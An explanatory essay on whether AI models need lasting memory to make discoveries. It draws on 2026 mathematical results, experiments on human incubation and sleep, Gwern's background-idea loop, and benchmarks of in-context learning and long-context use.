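Results from 2026 give these replies a lot of support. At the start of August, OpenAI announced that Astra, an unreleased model, had solved ten open problems. According to the company's statement in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 at an existing model's prices. Willison (2026) read this as a price per problem, and noted that OpenAI had not said how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. In most of the October results, a model solved an old problem from a single prompt, so it needed no memory between sessions. The Riemann proof then settled a question that many people had expected to require new mathematics.

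The single-prompt results fit the replies based on better training and better successor models. They may also fit the reply based on search, depending on how many attempts failed. They give almost no support to the idea that notes can replace memory, since a problem that takes one session doesn't test it.

Defenders of lasting learning answer that these results solve problems that had already been posed. Noam Brown of OpenAI conceded in August that Astra "isn't building new branches of mathematics", according to The Algorithmic Bridge. In *Grant Sanderson*, a mid-2026 interview with the creator of the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown, Patel admitted that he was "totally moving the goalpost". He now wanted to see models pose interesting problems and invent concepts that create or unify fields.

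Their example was group theory, the mathematics of symmetry. Joseph-Louis Lagrange noticed that solving an equation is connected to how expressions change when you permute their variables. The sum a + b + c + d never changes, while (a + b)(c + d) takes three different values. An expression with three values helps reduce an equation of degree four to one of degree three. Some fifty years later, Niels Henrik Abel proved that no general formula exists for degree five. Évariste Galois also reached that result, using the ideas that became group theory, but the French academy rejected his papers. Mathematicians took about a century to agree on the value of these ideas. A proof checker could have verified Abel's proof at once, but it could not have shown that Galois's would found a field.

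This is a fair account of what 2026 leaves open, although very few human mathematicians would meet the new standard either. The Riemann proof may yet count against the defenders. Sanderson had said that a proof might connect existing fields, as when the physicist Freeman Dyson recognised a formula about the zeros of the Riemann zeta function from his work on atomic nuclei. Or it might need a new body of theory, which Sanderson thought would take a different kind of ability from the one models had. The actual proof is so long that it is hard to say which form it took.

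The defenders also say that people often supplied the direction. Anthropic (2026), discussing a physics result from February, describes a pattern in which "humans identify the problem, models simplify and generalize". METR adds that a generic prompt can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and verifying the answer. How much this matters varies, because picking a problem from a public list takes far less human input than steering a proof for months.

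### Where the sides part

Five questions divide the two sides, and evidence could change minds on each of them.

1. What does incubation do for people? If a break mainly helps them to forget a wrong approach, a model gets much the same benefit from a new session. If the brain makes progress on the problem during the break, a model that runs no computation between sessions is missing something.
2. Can a model use a new concept that it has only met in its context? Amodei's view needs this to work for deep concepts as well as for facts about a job. Byrnes thinks it fails when the concepts are far enough from the training data.
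3. Do stored partial results add up? Tao said in the spring that AI tools were "really bad at creating partial progress". If a later attempt can start from the best notes or programs of earlier ones, losing the context matters much less.
4. Can long runs, or many parallel ones, replace depth? The answer depends on whether more computation lets a frozen model reach harder results or only finds the easy ones sooner.
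5. Who or what held the memory in the discoveries made so far? A proof that a mathematician guided over months is poor evidence about a model working alone, whereas a proof from one prompt shows that the model needed no memory from earlier sessions.

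## What experiments on incubation show, and what they imply for models

In the usual laboratory test of incubation, people work for a few minutes on a problem that most of them won't solve straight away. One group then takes a break to do something else before returning to it. A control group works on the problem for the same total time without a break. If more people in the first group solve it, psychologists call the difference an incubation effect. What this effect implies for language models depends on what the break does. The definition assumes nothing about that, as Seabrook and Dienes stress in *Incubation in Problem Solving as a Context Effect*.

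Incubation can have a large effect. In *A Review of Experimental Research on Incubation in Problem Solving and Creativity*, Dodds, Ward and Smith describe a puzzle that Silveira used in 1971. A man has four chains of three links each and wants them joined into one closed loop for 15 cents. Opening a link costs 2 cents and closing one costs 3. The solution is to take one chain apart and use its three links to join the other three chains. The more obvious method, joining the chains end to end, requires opening and closing four links and costs 20 cents. Among people who worked for 35 minutes without stopping, 38% found the solution, compared with 81% of those who took a break of three and a half hours after the first 13 minutes. In Silveira's first experiment, the difference was smaller, 47% against 61%, and not statistically significant. People she interrupted after only 3 minutes did no better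 than the control group.

*Does incubation enhance problem solving?* (Sio and Ormerod, 2009) pooled the experiments and found a positive average effect. *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving* (Gilhooly, 2016) reports this effect as d = 0.29 across 117 studies. Here d is the difference in mean scores between people who took a break and people who didn't, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals vary. If scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.29 means that an average person who takes a break does better than about 61% of people who don't. A newer analysis of 52 studies, *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024), found d = 0.39, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.25 to 0.53.

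Sio and Ormerod found that breaks helped more with open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a brick, than with puzzles that have one answer. Working longer before the break increased the benefit, and a demanding task during the break reduced it. On word puzzles, an easy task during the break helped more than rest did. Liu and colleagues found no difference between demanding and easy tasks, but found that the effect depended on whether people had seen misleading cues. So breaks do seem to help modestly, and the disagreement is mostly about why.

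### Forgetting a wrong approach

Fixation means being stuck on a wrong approach because it keeps coming to mind. If breaks work by weakening fixation, a break should not help people who never had a wrong idea. Dodds and colleagues report that Smith and Blankenship tested this in 1991 with word puzzles. Each puzzle gives three words, such as "cake", "blue" and "cottage", and the solver must find a fourth that goes with all of them, in this case "cheese". Some people saw misleading words with the puzzles. Everyone had 30 seconds per puzzle and then tried again, either at once or after reading a story for five minutes. The break helped only the people who had seen the misleading words. In similar experiments from 1989, people who took a break also remembered the misleading clue less well than people who worked without one.

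A change of surroundings may add to this. In *Old Problems in New Contexts* (Smith and Beda, 2019), 146 students memorised misleading words paired with photographs of places such as an airport or a restaurant. They then tried each puzzle while viewing the photograph paired with its misleading words, and solved 42%, compared with the usual 60%. They tried again a few seconds or about two minutes later, with either the same photograph or a new one. Waiting helped, and a new photograph helped further, but only after the wait. A second experiment with 120 students gave the same pattern. When the two experiments were combined, the greater benefit of a new photograph after a delay was barely statistically significant (p = 0.045).

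Breaks don't always make people drop a wrong approach. Dodds and colleagues describe an experiment by Dominowski and Jenrick in which, after a three-minute break, 73% of people went straight back to the method they had been trying. But Segal found that a break helped with a geometry puzzle whether it lasted 4 minutes or 12, and whether people spent it doing a crossword or leafing through newspapers. Gilhooly reports Segal's conclusion that moving attention away from the problem was enough.

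A model can set aside a failed attempt better than a person, because a new session removes it completely and at once. If incubation helps only by reducing fixation, losing the context between sessions is partly an advantage, and a stuck model should start again.

This works only if the wrong approach came from the context. Smith and Blankenship gave participants the misleading idea minutes before the test, so it was easy to forget. If the wrong approach comes from the weights, it will probably return in a fresh session. Human experts can have a similar problem. Smith and Beda note that useful knowledge can itself cause fixation without the person realising it.

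A reset also discards the useful parts of the first attempt, while a person who reads a story for five minutes still remembers most of what they worked out. Notes could preserve those parts, but a note describing the failed approach might, like the old photograph, bring that approach back to mind. One could test this by giving some fresh sessions only the useful intermediate results, others the results plus an account of what failed, and others nothing.

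### Noticing a chance clue

In 1995 Colleen Seifert and colleagues proposed that working on a problem before a break prepares people to notice clues during the break. When someone gets stuck, the problem stays in memory as an open question. If they later come across something relevant, perhaps while doing something else, the stored question makes the connection easier to see. Wiles's discovery in May 1993, which came while he was reading a paper, fits this account well.

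An experiment on memory gives the idea some support. In *Dynamic Memory Processes in Retrieving Answers to Questions*, Yaniv, Meyer and Davidson (1995) asked people for the words that matched a set of definitions, then tested them again later. Between the tests, people did a task that included some of the missing words. They were more likely to recall those words on the second test, and their earlier attempts seemed to affect how they took in the new material. Seabrook and Dienes object that trying the question first gave an extra benefit only when the exact answer appeared soon afterwards, which rarely happens in everyday life.

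Most laboratory tests with puzzles have not supported Seifert's account. In one, people saw hints such as "flake" for the answer "snow" during a break, and the hints helped only when the experimenters had told people to expect them. Shaw (2022), in *Diversity in Mathematical Insight Experiences in the Wild*, replies that these tests gave people little time to get stuck. People in the "snow" experiment had 10 seconds per puzzle. The experimenters also chose a single hint for everybody, while everyday life offers many different ones.

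Shaw therefore asked students to make a correct equation from 2, 3, 4, 5, + and =, using each exactly once. The answer is 3² = 4 + 5. Those who failed in the laboratory left and had up to three days to report a solution if one occurred to them. In the first study, 87 students solved the puzzle outside, and four of them mentioned a clue without being asked. One had been doing English homework on "Form and Power". The second study asked about clues directly, and 21 of 70 solvers said that something around them had helped. One of these had looked up at a mural with Einstein's E = mc² on it.

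These reports suggest that chance clues sometimes help, but they don't show how often. People may invent a cause afterwards, or miss a real one. Exponents are also common on a university campus, and Shaw's count doesn't include students who passed the same mural and still failed.

Seabrook and Dienes offer a simpler explanation, in which a new situation brings different ideas to mind. They gave 60 students anagrams such as OKMNEY. Before the first session, the students did a word search containing only animals or only fruit and vegetables, and before the second they did the other one. None of the answers appeared in the word searches. A break raised the share of animal, fruit and vegetable anagrams solved by an estimated 13 percentage points, but had no effect on anagrams of other words. Seabrook and Dienes conclude that a second context gives people another chance to find the answer, without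 any special memory of the unsolved problem.

The experimenters gave the students the same anagrams again, though, so nobody had to remember which ones were still unsolved. Shaw's students and Wiles did have to remember. A frozen model that reads a useful paper while working for one user has no access to a problem it failed to solve for another user last week. To apply the paper to that problem, it needs a stored list of open problems.

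Such a system would need fairly little compute. Suppose a laboratory keeps a list of 200 open problems, each with a paragraph on what an answer would have to provide. The list might take 30,000 tokens, which fits easily in a context window. A model could read it alongside each new paper and look for matches, so a thousand papers a day would need a thousand readings. Getting the paragraphs right would be harder than the matching, because each must describe exactly what kind of construction the missing step requires.

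### Work outside awareness

Poincaré believed that his mind kept working on mathematics while he was away from it, and many people have the same impression of their own minds. The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis tested the idea in the laboratory in 2004, using choices instead of creative problems. People read a long list of facts about several cars or apartments. Some then thought carefully about which was best, while others did an unrelated task before choosing. In six experiments by supporters of the idea, 62% of the distracted people chose the best option, compared with 31% of those who had thought carefully.

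Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015), in *On making the right choice*, tried to repeat this under the conditions supporters considered ideal. They showed 399 students 48 facts about four cars or four apartments, for 2.5 seconds each. The best option had nine good features out of twelve, two had six, and the worst had three. Every student made one choice after deliberating and another after three minutes of word-search puzzles. They chose correctly 58.2% of the time after deliberation and 61.9% after distraction, not a significant difference. A statistical comparison favoured no effect, by nearly eight to one, over the effect supporters had predicted.

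They also pooled 61 results from this kind of choice task. The average effect was 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant results in favour of distraction came from the smaller, less precise studies. That pattern appears when small studies without significant results stay unpublished. After they corrected for it, the average fell to 0.018, practically zero.

This is strong evidence against the idea that unconscious thought helps people choose cars, but weaker evidence about creative problems. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took 23 seconds on average, so the task was very different from being stuck on a proof.

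Gilhooly defends the unconscious-work explanation with a different design, in which the break comes immediately after the instructions. People learn that they will have to think of unusual uses for an object, but they do something else before they start. They have had no time to become fixated, so forgetting a wrong approach can't explain a benefit. In his experiments, people who had this early break produced more ideas, and more novel ones, than people who had no break. The early break also helped more than one in the middle of the work.

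Gilhooly found no sign that participants were secretly thinking about the object during the break. Secret thinking should have made them worse at the filler task, either anagrams or imagining rotated shapes, but they did no worse than people who did that task on its own.

So the idea that unconscious work helps creativity has survived some sensible tests, but no one has run a replication as large as Nieuwenstein's. Gilhooly also cites an earlier pooled analysis of 92 decision studies to support taking breaks before conscious work, but that evidence looks much weaker after Nieuwenstein and colleagues' correction. Even the review *Creativity* (Ritter and Dijksterhuis, 2014) accepts that the factors known to change the effect can't show whether it comes from unconscious work, relaxation or forgetting.

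### Sleep, and ideas away from the desk

Sleep keeps people away from a problem for hours, with little chance that they secretly keep working on it consciously. *Sleep Inspires Insight*, published by Ullrich Wagner and colleagues in 2004, used a number task with a hidden rule. People could follow the instructions slowly, or find the rule and skip most of the steps. They practised, then slept or stayed awake for eight hours, and tried again. Of those who slept, 59% found the rule, compared with 23% of those who stayed awake. Sleep without the earlier practice gave no advantage.

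In *Sleep Onset Is a Creative Sweet Spot* (2021), Célia Lacaux and colleagues used a similar task with 103 people and a rest of only 20 minutes. Each person held an object that would fall and wake them if they dozed off. Of those who spent at least 15 seconds in N1, the lightest stage of sleep, 83% later found the rule, compared with 30% of those who stayed awake. The benefit disappeared in people who went on to N2, a deeper stage.

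Anika Löwe and colleagues found almost the opposite in 2025. After a 20-minute nap, about 86% of people who had reached N2 discovered a hidden regularity in a visual task, compared with 64% of those who reached only N1 and 56% of those who stayed awake. Monika Schönauer and colleagues reported a clearer negative result in a 2018 paper, *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*. The positive results mostly involve finding a pattern in material that people have just practised, so sleep may help with that but do little for a problem that needs a new idea.

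Karen Konkoly and colleagues (2026) tried to influence people's dreams by playing sounds during REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams. The sleepers associated these sounds with particular unsolved puzzles. They later solved 42% of the puzzles they had dreamed about and 17% of the others. This doesn't prove that the dreams helped, because people may dream more about the puzzles they are most interested in or closest to solving.

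Sleep experiments are short compared with research careers, and most other incubation experiments are even shorter, with breaks of minutes or hours. They therefore provide very little evidence about how spending years on a problem affects a person. Dodds and colleagues found one exception from 1938, in which people took two to three weeks to write a proposal for a scientific study and kept a diary. Scientists rated their proposals higher than those of people who had answered in one sitting. But nobody had told the diary group to stop working on the problem, so they may just have spent more hours on it.

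Famous stories are weak evidence for incubation. Gilhooly notes that the popular accounts of Coleridge, Mozart and the chemist Kekulé receiving finished work in dreams or flashes have turned out to be false, and that Poincaré was describing events from nearly 30 years earlier.

For *When the Muses Strike* (2019), Shelly Gable and colleagues asked professional writers and physicists each day about their most creative idea, and what they had been doing and thinking when it came. About a fifth of the ideas came while the person was neither working nor thinking about the subject. The participants rated these ideas as no more creative or important than the rest, although the ideas were more likely to get them past an impasse. Most ideas came to people who were working or at least thinking about the problem, which a model can also do. We can't tell from the diaries whether the other fifth came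 from unconscious work, a chance clue or a fresh look.

### A loop for background thinking

If the brain does keep combining ideas in the background, a model would need a process that runs when nobody has asked it anything. Gwern designed one in *LLM Daydreaming*, after noticing that thoughts often come to people about things they haven't considered for years. He suspects that the brain keeps trying out pairs of memories and lets only the interesting results reach consciousness. His version for a language model has five steps:

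1. A program draws two items at random from a store of facts and ideas.
2. A model looks for a connection between them that isn't obvious. The prompt suggests an analogy, a shared problem, a contradiction or a new research question.
3. A second model, acting as critic, scores the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. If the scores are high enough, the program adds the result to the store. Developers could also train the model on it.
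5. The program draws another pair.

A store of 10,000 ideas contains 49,995,000 pairs. If each pair took 2,000 tokens to explore and judge, one full pass would take about 100 billion tokens. Each idea the program adds creates at least 10,000 more pairs, so the supply doesn't run out. Gwern thinks pairs are enough even for discoveries that combine three ideas, because the program can save a combination of two and later pair it with the third. The program would miss a discovery in which no two of the three ideas look interesting together.

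He estimates that the loop would need up to 20 units of background thinking for each unit of ordinary work. This rough upper limit is based on how people seem to think, not on measurements of any system. Few users would pay 20 times as much for an occasional insight, so he expects the buyers to be researchers and AI companies. A company could run the loop on an expensive model and train smaller models on the results.

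The critic's task is the hardest. Suppose one pair in a million is valuable, which makes about 50 in the store. A critic that recognised all 50 and wrongly accepted only one bad pair in a thousand would still approve about 50,000 bad ones. Those would go back into the store and be used in further combinations. Gwern recognises this danger and asks whether an outside judge should check results before the program saves them.

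He also suggests retrying old pairs, since a combination that meant nothing last year may mean something now. This makes sense for a person, who has learned things in the meantime. A frozen model given the same two items will produce much the same answer, apart from random variation, unless the program also supplies newer material or developers update the weights.

It also isn't clear that random pairing imitates the right process. *The Eyes as a Mirror of the Unconscious*, a paper that uses pupil dilation to study insight, argues that solving an insight problem involves a hidden, analytic search aimed at a goal. If so, a better imitation would pair each item on the list of open problems with everything else. With 200 problems and 10,000 ideas, that makes 2 million pairs, about 4% of all possible pairs. But it would give up what Gwern cared about most, connections that nobody would think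 to ask for.

Researchers have built systems that resemble parts of the loop. *The Ramon Llull's Thinking Machine for Automated Ideation* (2025) takes its name from a medieval scholar who combined concepts by turning three concentric disks. Its system picks elements from three lists according to a template, and a language model turns the combination into the title and abstract of a possible paper. Three lists of 100 elements give a million combinations. The system stops at the abstract, and the paper leaves plans for carrying out the research to future work, so it can't show whether any of the ideas are true or useful.

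*ReMIND* (2026) borrows from sleep more directly. One copy of a model, the "wake" module, gives a steady answer to a prompt. A "dream" module runs at a high temperature, a setting that makes the model choose unlikely tokens more often, and so produces stranger associations. The researchers varied the prompts, temperatures, answer lengths and random seeds to test whether the resulting ideas differed from ordinary answers. This is a much easier test to pass than making a discovery, and the process still begins with someone's prompt.

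A proper test of Gwern's proposal would run the loop for weeks, return accepted ideas to the store, and count how many passed checks by experts or experiments. It would also need a control that used the same number of tokens on direct questions. OpenAI's single-prompt results from October suggest that this control would be hard to beat.

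## Whether a new concept can be used from the context or must be in the weights

Gwern's loop combines ideas that a model already has. Some discoveries also need an idea that is new to the model, which may first appear in its context window. Can the model then reason with that concept as fluently as with the ones in its weights, define a second concept in terms of it, and build a third on top of that? Byrnes doubts that it can for distant subjects, while Amodei is more hopeful.

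A context window of a million tokens has plenty of room for the material. It holds roughly 750,000 words, or seven or eight long books, and that many textbooks would cover a good part of a mathematics degree.

### An invented concept and one built on it

Let the tilt of a whole number be the sum of its odd divisors minus the sum of its even ones. The divisors of 6 are 1, 2, 3 and 6, so its tilt is (1 + 3) − (2 + 6) = −4.

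One lemma is that if m is odd, the tilt of 2m is minus the tilt of m. All the divisors of m are odd, so its tilt is their sum, S. The divisors of 2m are those numbers and their doubles, so the tilt of 2m is S − 2S = −S.

Two numbers are partners if their tilts add up to zero. By the lemma, every odd number m has 2m as a partner. The problem is to find a partner of 15 other than 30.

1. The definition of partners turns this into a search for a number whose tilt is minus the tilt of 15.
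2. The definition of tilt gives 1 + 3 + 5 + 15 = 24, so the target is −24. The solver has to keep hold of this number and its sign.
3. The lemma changes the search again. The solver now needs an odd number m, other than 15, whose divisors add up to 24, and must remember to double it at the end.
4. The number 23 works, because 1 + 23 = 24. The answer is 46.
5. The definition of tilt confirms it: (1 + 23) − (2 + 46) = −24.

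The divisors of 14 also add up to 24. A solver who remembered the lemma but forgot the word "odd" might therefore answer 28, whose tilt is −40.

Current models should be able to do this easily. They can write down each result as they go, and the concepts they need, such as divisors, odd numbers and the idea of a proof, are already in their weights. In Byrnes's imagined textbook, those concepts would be new too, and there would be many more levels. If every concept uses two from the level below, spelling one out in basic terms takes 8 terms at level three and more than a million at level twenty. Mathematicians avoid this by learning to treat a concept like "partner" as a single unit. The dispute is whether a model can do the same with a concept it has only just read.

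### How a frozen network can learn as it reads

Johannes von Oswald and colleagues worked out one possible mechanism in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022). It uses attention, the part of a transformer that compares the current token with earlier ones and collects information from those that match.

Suppose the context contains N pairs of numbers (xᵢ, yᵢ) that follow a hidden rule y = w · x, and then a new number x* whose y is missing. Ordinary training would start from w = 0 and repeatedly correct it:

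w ← w + (η/N) · Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ) · xᵢ

After one correction, the prediction for x* is

(η/N) · Σ yᵢ · (xᵢ · x*)

The prediction after one step of training is a sum over the earlier examples, in which each yᵢ is multiplied by the product of its xᵢ with x*. A simple form of attention computes this sum, so one layer can produce the same prediction as one step of training without changing any of the network's weights. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), a step size η of 0.2 and x* = 3, the predictions after successive steps are 3, 4.5 and 5.25, approaching the correct answer of 6.

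Von Oswald and colleagues trained small transformers on problems like this and found that the networks had learned something very close to this calculation. Deeper networks behaved as if they took several steps. It isn't clear how much of what a large language model does with a textbook works this way. Byrnes accepts the result for a small number of updates but doubts that it holds for millions.

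Michael Laskin and colleagues made a bolder claim in *In-context Reinforcement Learning with Algorithm Distillation* (2022), the paper that Byrnes and a commenter argued over. They recorded programs learning by trial and error, then trained a transformer to predict each next action from the record so far. In one task, an agent had to find an invisible goal in a dark room of 9 × 9 squares. They then froze the transformer's weights and gave it rooms with new goals. With its earlier attempts in the context, the transformer did better from one attempt to the next, so it seemed to have learned how to learn.

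Byrnes hesitates to take this at face value. The task is also much smaller than working out what a matrix is. In a room with 81 squares, the network needs only about six bits of information to locate the goal, and its training has already taught it that there is a goal to look for.

One of Byrnes's commenters asked whether in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference, in which a learner starts with a stock of hypotheses and shifts belief towards those that fit the evidence. For a hypothesis h and data D, the rule is

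P(h | D) ∝ P(D | h) · P(h)

If P(h) is zero at the start, no amount of data can raise it. Byrnes replied that such a learner can only do as well as its stock of hypotheses allows, and that the truth about a really new field would lie far outside a model's stock, however long the context. This is probably his best argument, but it depends on what the stock contains. Tilt is a new concept made entirely of old parts, so a model that can combine its parts freely can form it. Byrnes's argument works only if there are concepts that a model can't practically assemble in this way.

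### One language from one book

The best-known early test, *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer et al., 2023), used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the internet. It gave models material from a grammar, a word list and a few hundred sentences with translations. It scored their translations from 0 to 100 by how many short runs of letters they shared with a reference translation. The best model scored 44.7 translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while a person who had learned from the same materials scored 51.6 and 57.0.

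Models of that time couldn't fit the whole book into their context. By 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 could, and Google reported that the model translated into Kalamang about as well as the human learner. This looked like strong evidence that a model could learn a subject from a book without changes to its weights.

In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?* (2024), Seth Aycock and colleagues then tested which parts of the book the models were using by separating its example sentences from its explanations of grammar. Almost all the benefit for translation came from the examples. A small conventional translation model fine-tuned on the examples did about as well as the language model with the book.

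This result weakens the grammar book as evidence against Byrnes, because a textbook on a new science consists largely of explanations. But it doesn't prove that models can't use explanations. Grammatical information did help when the task was about grammar itself, such as labelling the parts of a sentence. Explanations may also be a poor way for anybody to learn to translate. The models tested were from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of what a current model would get from the same chapters.

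Even a perfect score would not have refuted Byrnes's main claim. The Kalamang words were new to the models, but the grammar explains the language using concepts the models already knew, such as verbs, pronouns and possession, which linguists use for thousands of other languages.

### The same facts in the context and in the weights

Small collections of facts are often more useful to a model in the context than in the weights, although Byrnes's argument suggests that knowledge should be more useful in the weights. In *On the Generalization of Language Models from In-Context Learning and Finetuning*, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues (2025) either put invented material in a model's context or fine-tuned the model on the same material, then asked for conclusions that the text did not state. In a problem of this type, a model might read that every dax is a wug and every wug is a fep, and have to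 conclude that every dax is a fep.

Models generally drew such conclusions more flexibly from the context than from fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models had particular trouble with reversals. For example, a model fine-tuned on "Ada Brill composed *Night Harbour*" may be unable to say who composed *Night Harbour*. This is partly because the update rule makes the model better at predicting the title after the name, but does nothing directly for predicting the name after the title. When the sentence is in the context, the model can use both the name and the title when it answers. Fine-tuned models did handle some reversals when the facts belonged to a larger structure of knowledge.

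Lampinen and colleagues also narrowed the gap by having a model work out consequences of the facts in its context and adding them to the training text. Fine-tuning on this larger text generalised better than fine-tuning on the original.

So putting a page of text into the weights does not by itself turn information into knowledge. Byrnes could fairly answer that students don't learn linear algebra by memorising a page either. They do hundreds of exercises, and the added consequences in Lampinen's experiment are a little like exercises. The experiment also needed only short chains of inference, and "dax" is just a new name for a category, which is a familiar kind of thing.

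### Invented laws, languages and mathematics

Tests from 2026 use material that is closer to new concepts. For *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), experts spent about 20 hours writing each of 500 contexts and its tasks. Some contexts describe an invented programming language or the legal system of a fictional country. Others alter real mathematical definitions or use obscure recent documents. The 1,899 tasks depend on this material, and a model without the contexts solved fewer than 1% of them. With the contexts, ten leading models of the time solved 17.2% on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%.

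Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks that involved applying laws and regulations, but most solved under 15% of those on new mathematical systems, which are the closest material in the test to Byrnes's textbook. The models averaged only 11.8% on tasks where they had to work out a law from data or act inside a simulated world, instead of applying a rule stated in the context. More reasoning helped only a little, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2% to 23.7%.

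These scores probably understate how well models understand. A task has about 17 criteria on average, and an answer must meet all of them to pass. In one task, Gemini 3 Pro had to plan an urgent drone delivery using the drone's documentation, and the user demanded a command that did not exist. The model correctly refused to use the command but failed because it left out a compulsory request for airspace.

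Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined such failures in *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*. GPT-5.1 met 76% of the criteria but solved only 22.55% of the tasks. In 281 tasks it missed exactly one criterion, and three quarters of those misses concerned a local rule, such as a required format or the order of steps, rather than a fact. Twelve existing methods, including better ways of searching the context, gained less than a point. But when the researchers asked the model to list the rules before it answered, its lists covered 94.4% of the local-rule criteria. They then had it answer from its list, check the answer and repair it, which raised the share of solved tasks to 28.14%.

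So GPT-5.1 could often find and state a rule that it failed to follow. Byrnes describes a different weakness, where a model reads a page and can't make sense of it. But overlooked rules don't explain all the failures. The 281 near misses are about 15% of the tasks, and in more than 60% of the tasks the model missed at least two criteria. GPT-5.1 is also several generations old, so these numbers better show what kind of mistake models make than how often current models make it.

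Training can improve the skill. *Context-CoT* (2026) reports that a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 12.85% on the same test after training on worked examples of reasoning from a given context, up from 9.06%. Training it only on the answers helped little. This modestly supports the commenter who told Byrnes that training could teach models to explain new material to themselves.

### Longer contexts

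The contexts in that test average about 10,000 tokens, a hundredth of a large context window. A textbook would be far longer, and *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) points out that a model that accepts a long input does not necessarily use it well. Early long-context models could fail to find a single planted sentence. Leading models have nearly mastered that task, but they still have trouble when the answer isn't stated in the text.

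*LEAPS* (Yen, Mani and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 models on inputs of 8,000 to 512,000 tokens. Some tasks required a model to follow a changing situation, such as tracking which cup hides a ball through a long series of swaps. Others required it to learn a pattern, such as studying a chess player's past games and then predicting the next move in an unfamiliar position. Models with nearly perfect recall did much worse on both kinds of task as inputs grew. At 512,000 tokens, leading models from mid-2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, often did no better than simple baseline strategies at following cups, piles of coins or orders in a market.

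Accumulated errors can explain why models lose track of cups. A model that handles each swap correctly 99.9% of the time will get through 1,000 swaps without a mistake only 37% of the time. The decline in learning patterns matters more here and is more surprising, because each additional game is evidence about a player's style and should help a good learner. Models sometimes did improve up to moderate lengths, but they got worse at long ones.

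However, Yen and colleagues told the models not to use code and limited thinking models to about 16,000 tokens of reasoning, far too few to write down every swap in an input thirty times as long. Some models ran out of tokens before they answered, and thinking models often did worse than the base models they came from.

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) gives a more exact account of what is hard to follow, using variables in a computer program:

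| What can happen to a variable | Example | Leading models |
|---|---|---|
| It gets a value once and keeps it | x = 4 | Do well |
| It can get a new value | x = 4, later x = 2 | Do well |
| Its new value can depend on its old one | x = x + 5 | Get much worse as the sequence grows |
| Variables can take each other's values | x and y swap | Get much worse as the sequence grows |

On the hardest problems, the Gemini, Claude and GPT models scored close to zero. Swaps should be hard in theory, because if a widely held conjecture about computation is true, a standard transformer can't follow arbitrarily long sequences of them without writing out intermediate steps, which takes tokens.

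Using a new concept from the context is probably harder when developing a theory than when reading a textbook, where a definition normally keeps its meaning once introduced. Mathematicians developing a theory change a definition when it turns out to be slightly wrong, and then every lemma that used it may need changing too. A model that does this within one context has to keep track of which version of each result still holds.

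Some current models benefit from more context. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* tests whether models improve at an obscure board game when they play it repeatedly and take notes. When the record of play gets too long, software compresses it into a summary. Epoch AI compared compressing the record at 250,000 tokens with compressing it when the context window was about 90% full. Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 percentage points lower with the shorter limit, while GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 points higher and Claude Opus 5 scored 4.3 points higher. Epoch AI found that only the Fable models benefited significantly from the longer context. This supports Amodei's view that poor use of long contexts is an engineering problem, since at least one company seems to have made progress on it.

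Keeping the original material can also work better than condensing it. On Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*, which gives models sequences of related tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged a reward of 0.196 with in-context learning and 0.132 with a notepad. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.189 and 0.104.

### The untested parts of Byrnes's claim

Byrnes's claim covers understanding a distant field, criticising it and building on it. Researchers have mostly tested understanding, and only on material fairly close to what models know, such as the laws of a fictional country. Models clearly get something from the context on such material, because they solve almost nothing without it. Byrnes would predict their low scores on invented mathematics, but the scores may be low simply because a careless mistake is more likely to make an answer wrong on those tasks.

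None of these tests asked a model to criticise a new theory. One way to test this would be to put two contradictory lemmas in the textbook, then set a problem that uses only one of them. A reader who understood the subject might notice the contradiction unprompted.

The proofs of 2026 give some indirect evidence about building on new results. The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long, so it must contain a vast number of intermediate results, with later ones relying on earlier ones. At ten tokens a line, it would fill 170 context windows of a million tokens each. Claude could not have had the whole proof in view, and presumably used many earlier results from their statements alone, as in the problem about partners, where the lemma was used without repeating its proof. Claude was therefore building on a large scale with results that were not in its weights at the start, but it began from mathematics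 it knew very well and had Alpöge to guide it.

Nobody has tested a truly distant field. Byrnes's experiment with linear algebra would test one, but it would be hard to run fairly. Mathematicians developed matrices and vector spaces largely in the 19th century, and the amount of text that survives from before then is tiny compared with a modern training set. A model trained only on that text might fail because it was weak at everything. Removing linear algebra from modern text would also be difficult, because physics, statistics and computing all use it.

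A more practical test would use a long series of invented definitions, each building only on earlier ones, as the definition of "partners" used "tilt". The experimenters would record how far into the series a model could still answer correctly. One copy of the model would have the text in its context. Another would train on the same text, with exercises, and then answer without it. Byrnes should expect the trained copy to get much further, whereas Amodei should expect a good long context to work nearly as well. Lampinen's results suggest that the exercises would matter a great deal, and that without them the trained copy could even do worse than the copy with the text in context.

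## Methods that let a model train on its own work

Somebody has to choose the text and exercises for a model that learns a new subject in its weights. Researchers have also built systems in which a model supplies much of this material itself. These systems mostly follow the same loop:

1. The model produces some work, such as a proof, a program or a list of conclusions from a document.
2. A judge scores the work. The judge may be a proof checker, a timer, a set of questions or another model.
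3. A program turns the better work into training data.
4. Training on that data changes the weights.
5. The changed model tries again.

Companies already train models on the models' own work before release. Test-time training does this during use, changing a model's weights while it works on a particular problem or document. A search with a frozen model can also make attempts, score them and keep the best, but the model's weights stay the same from one attempt to the next.

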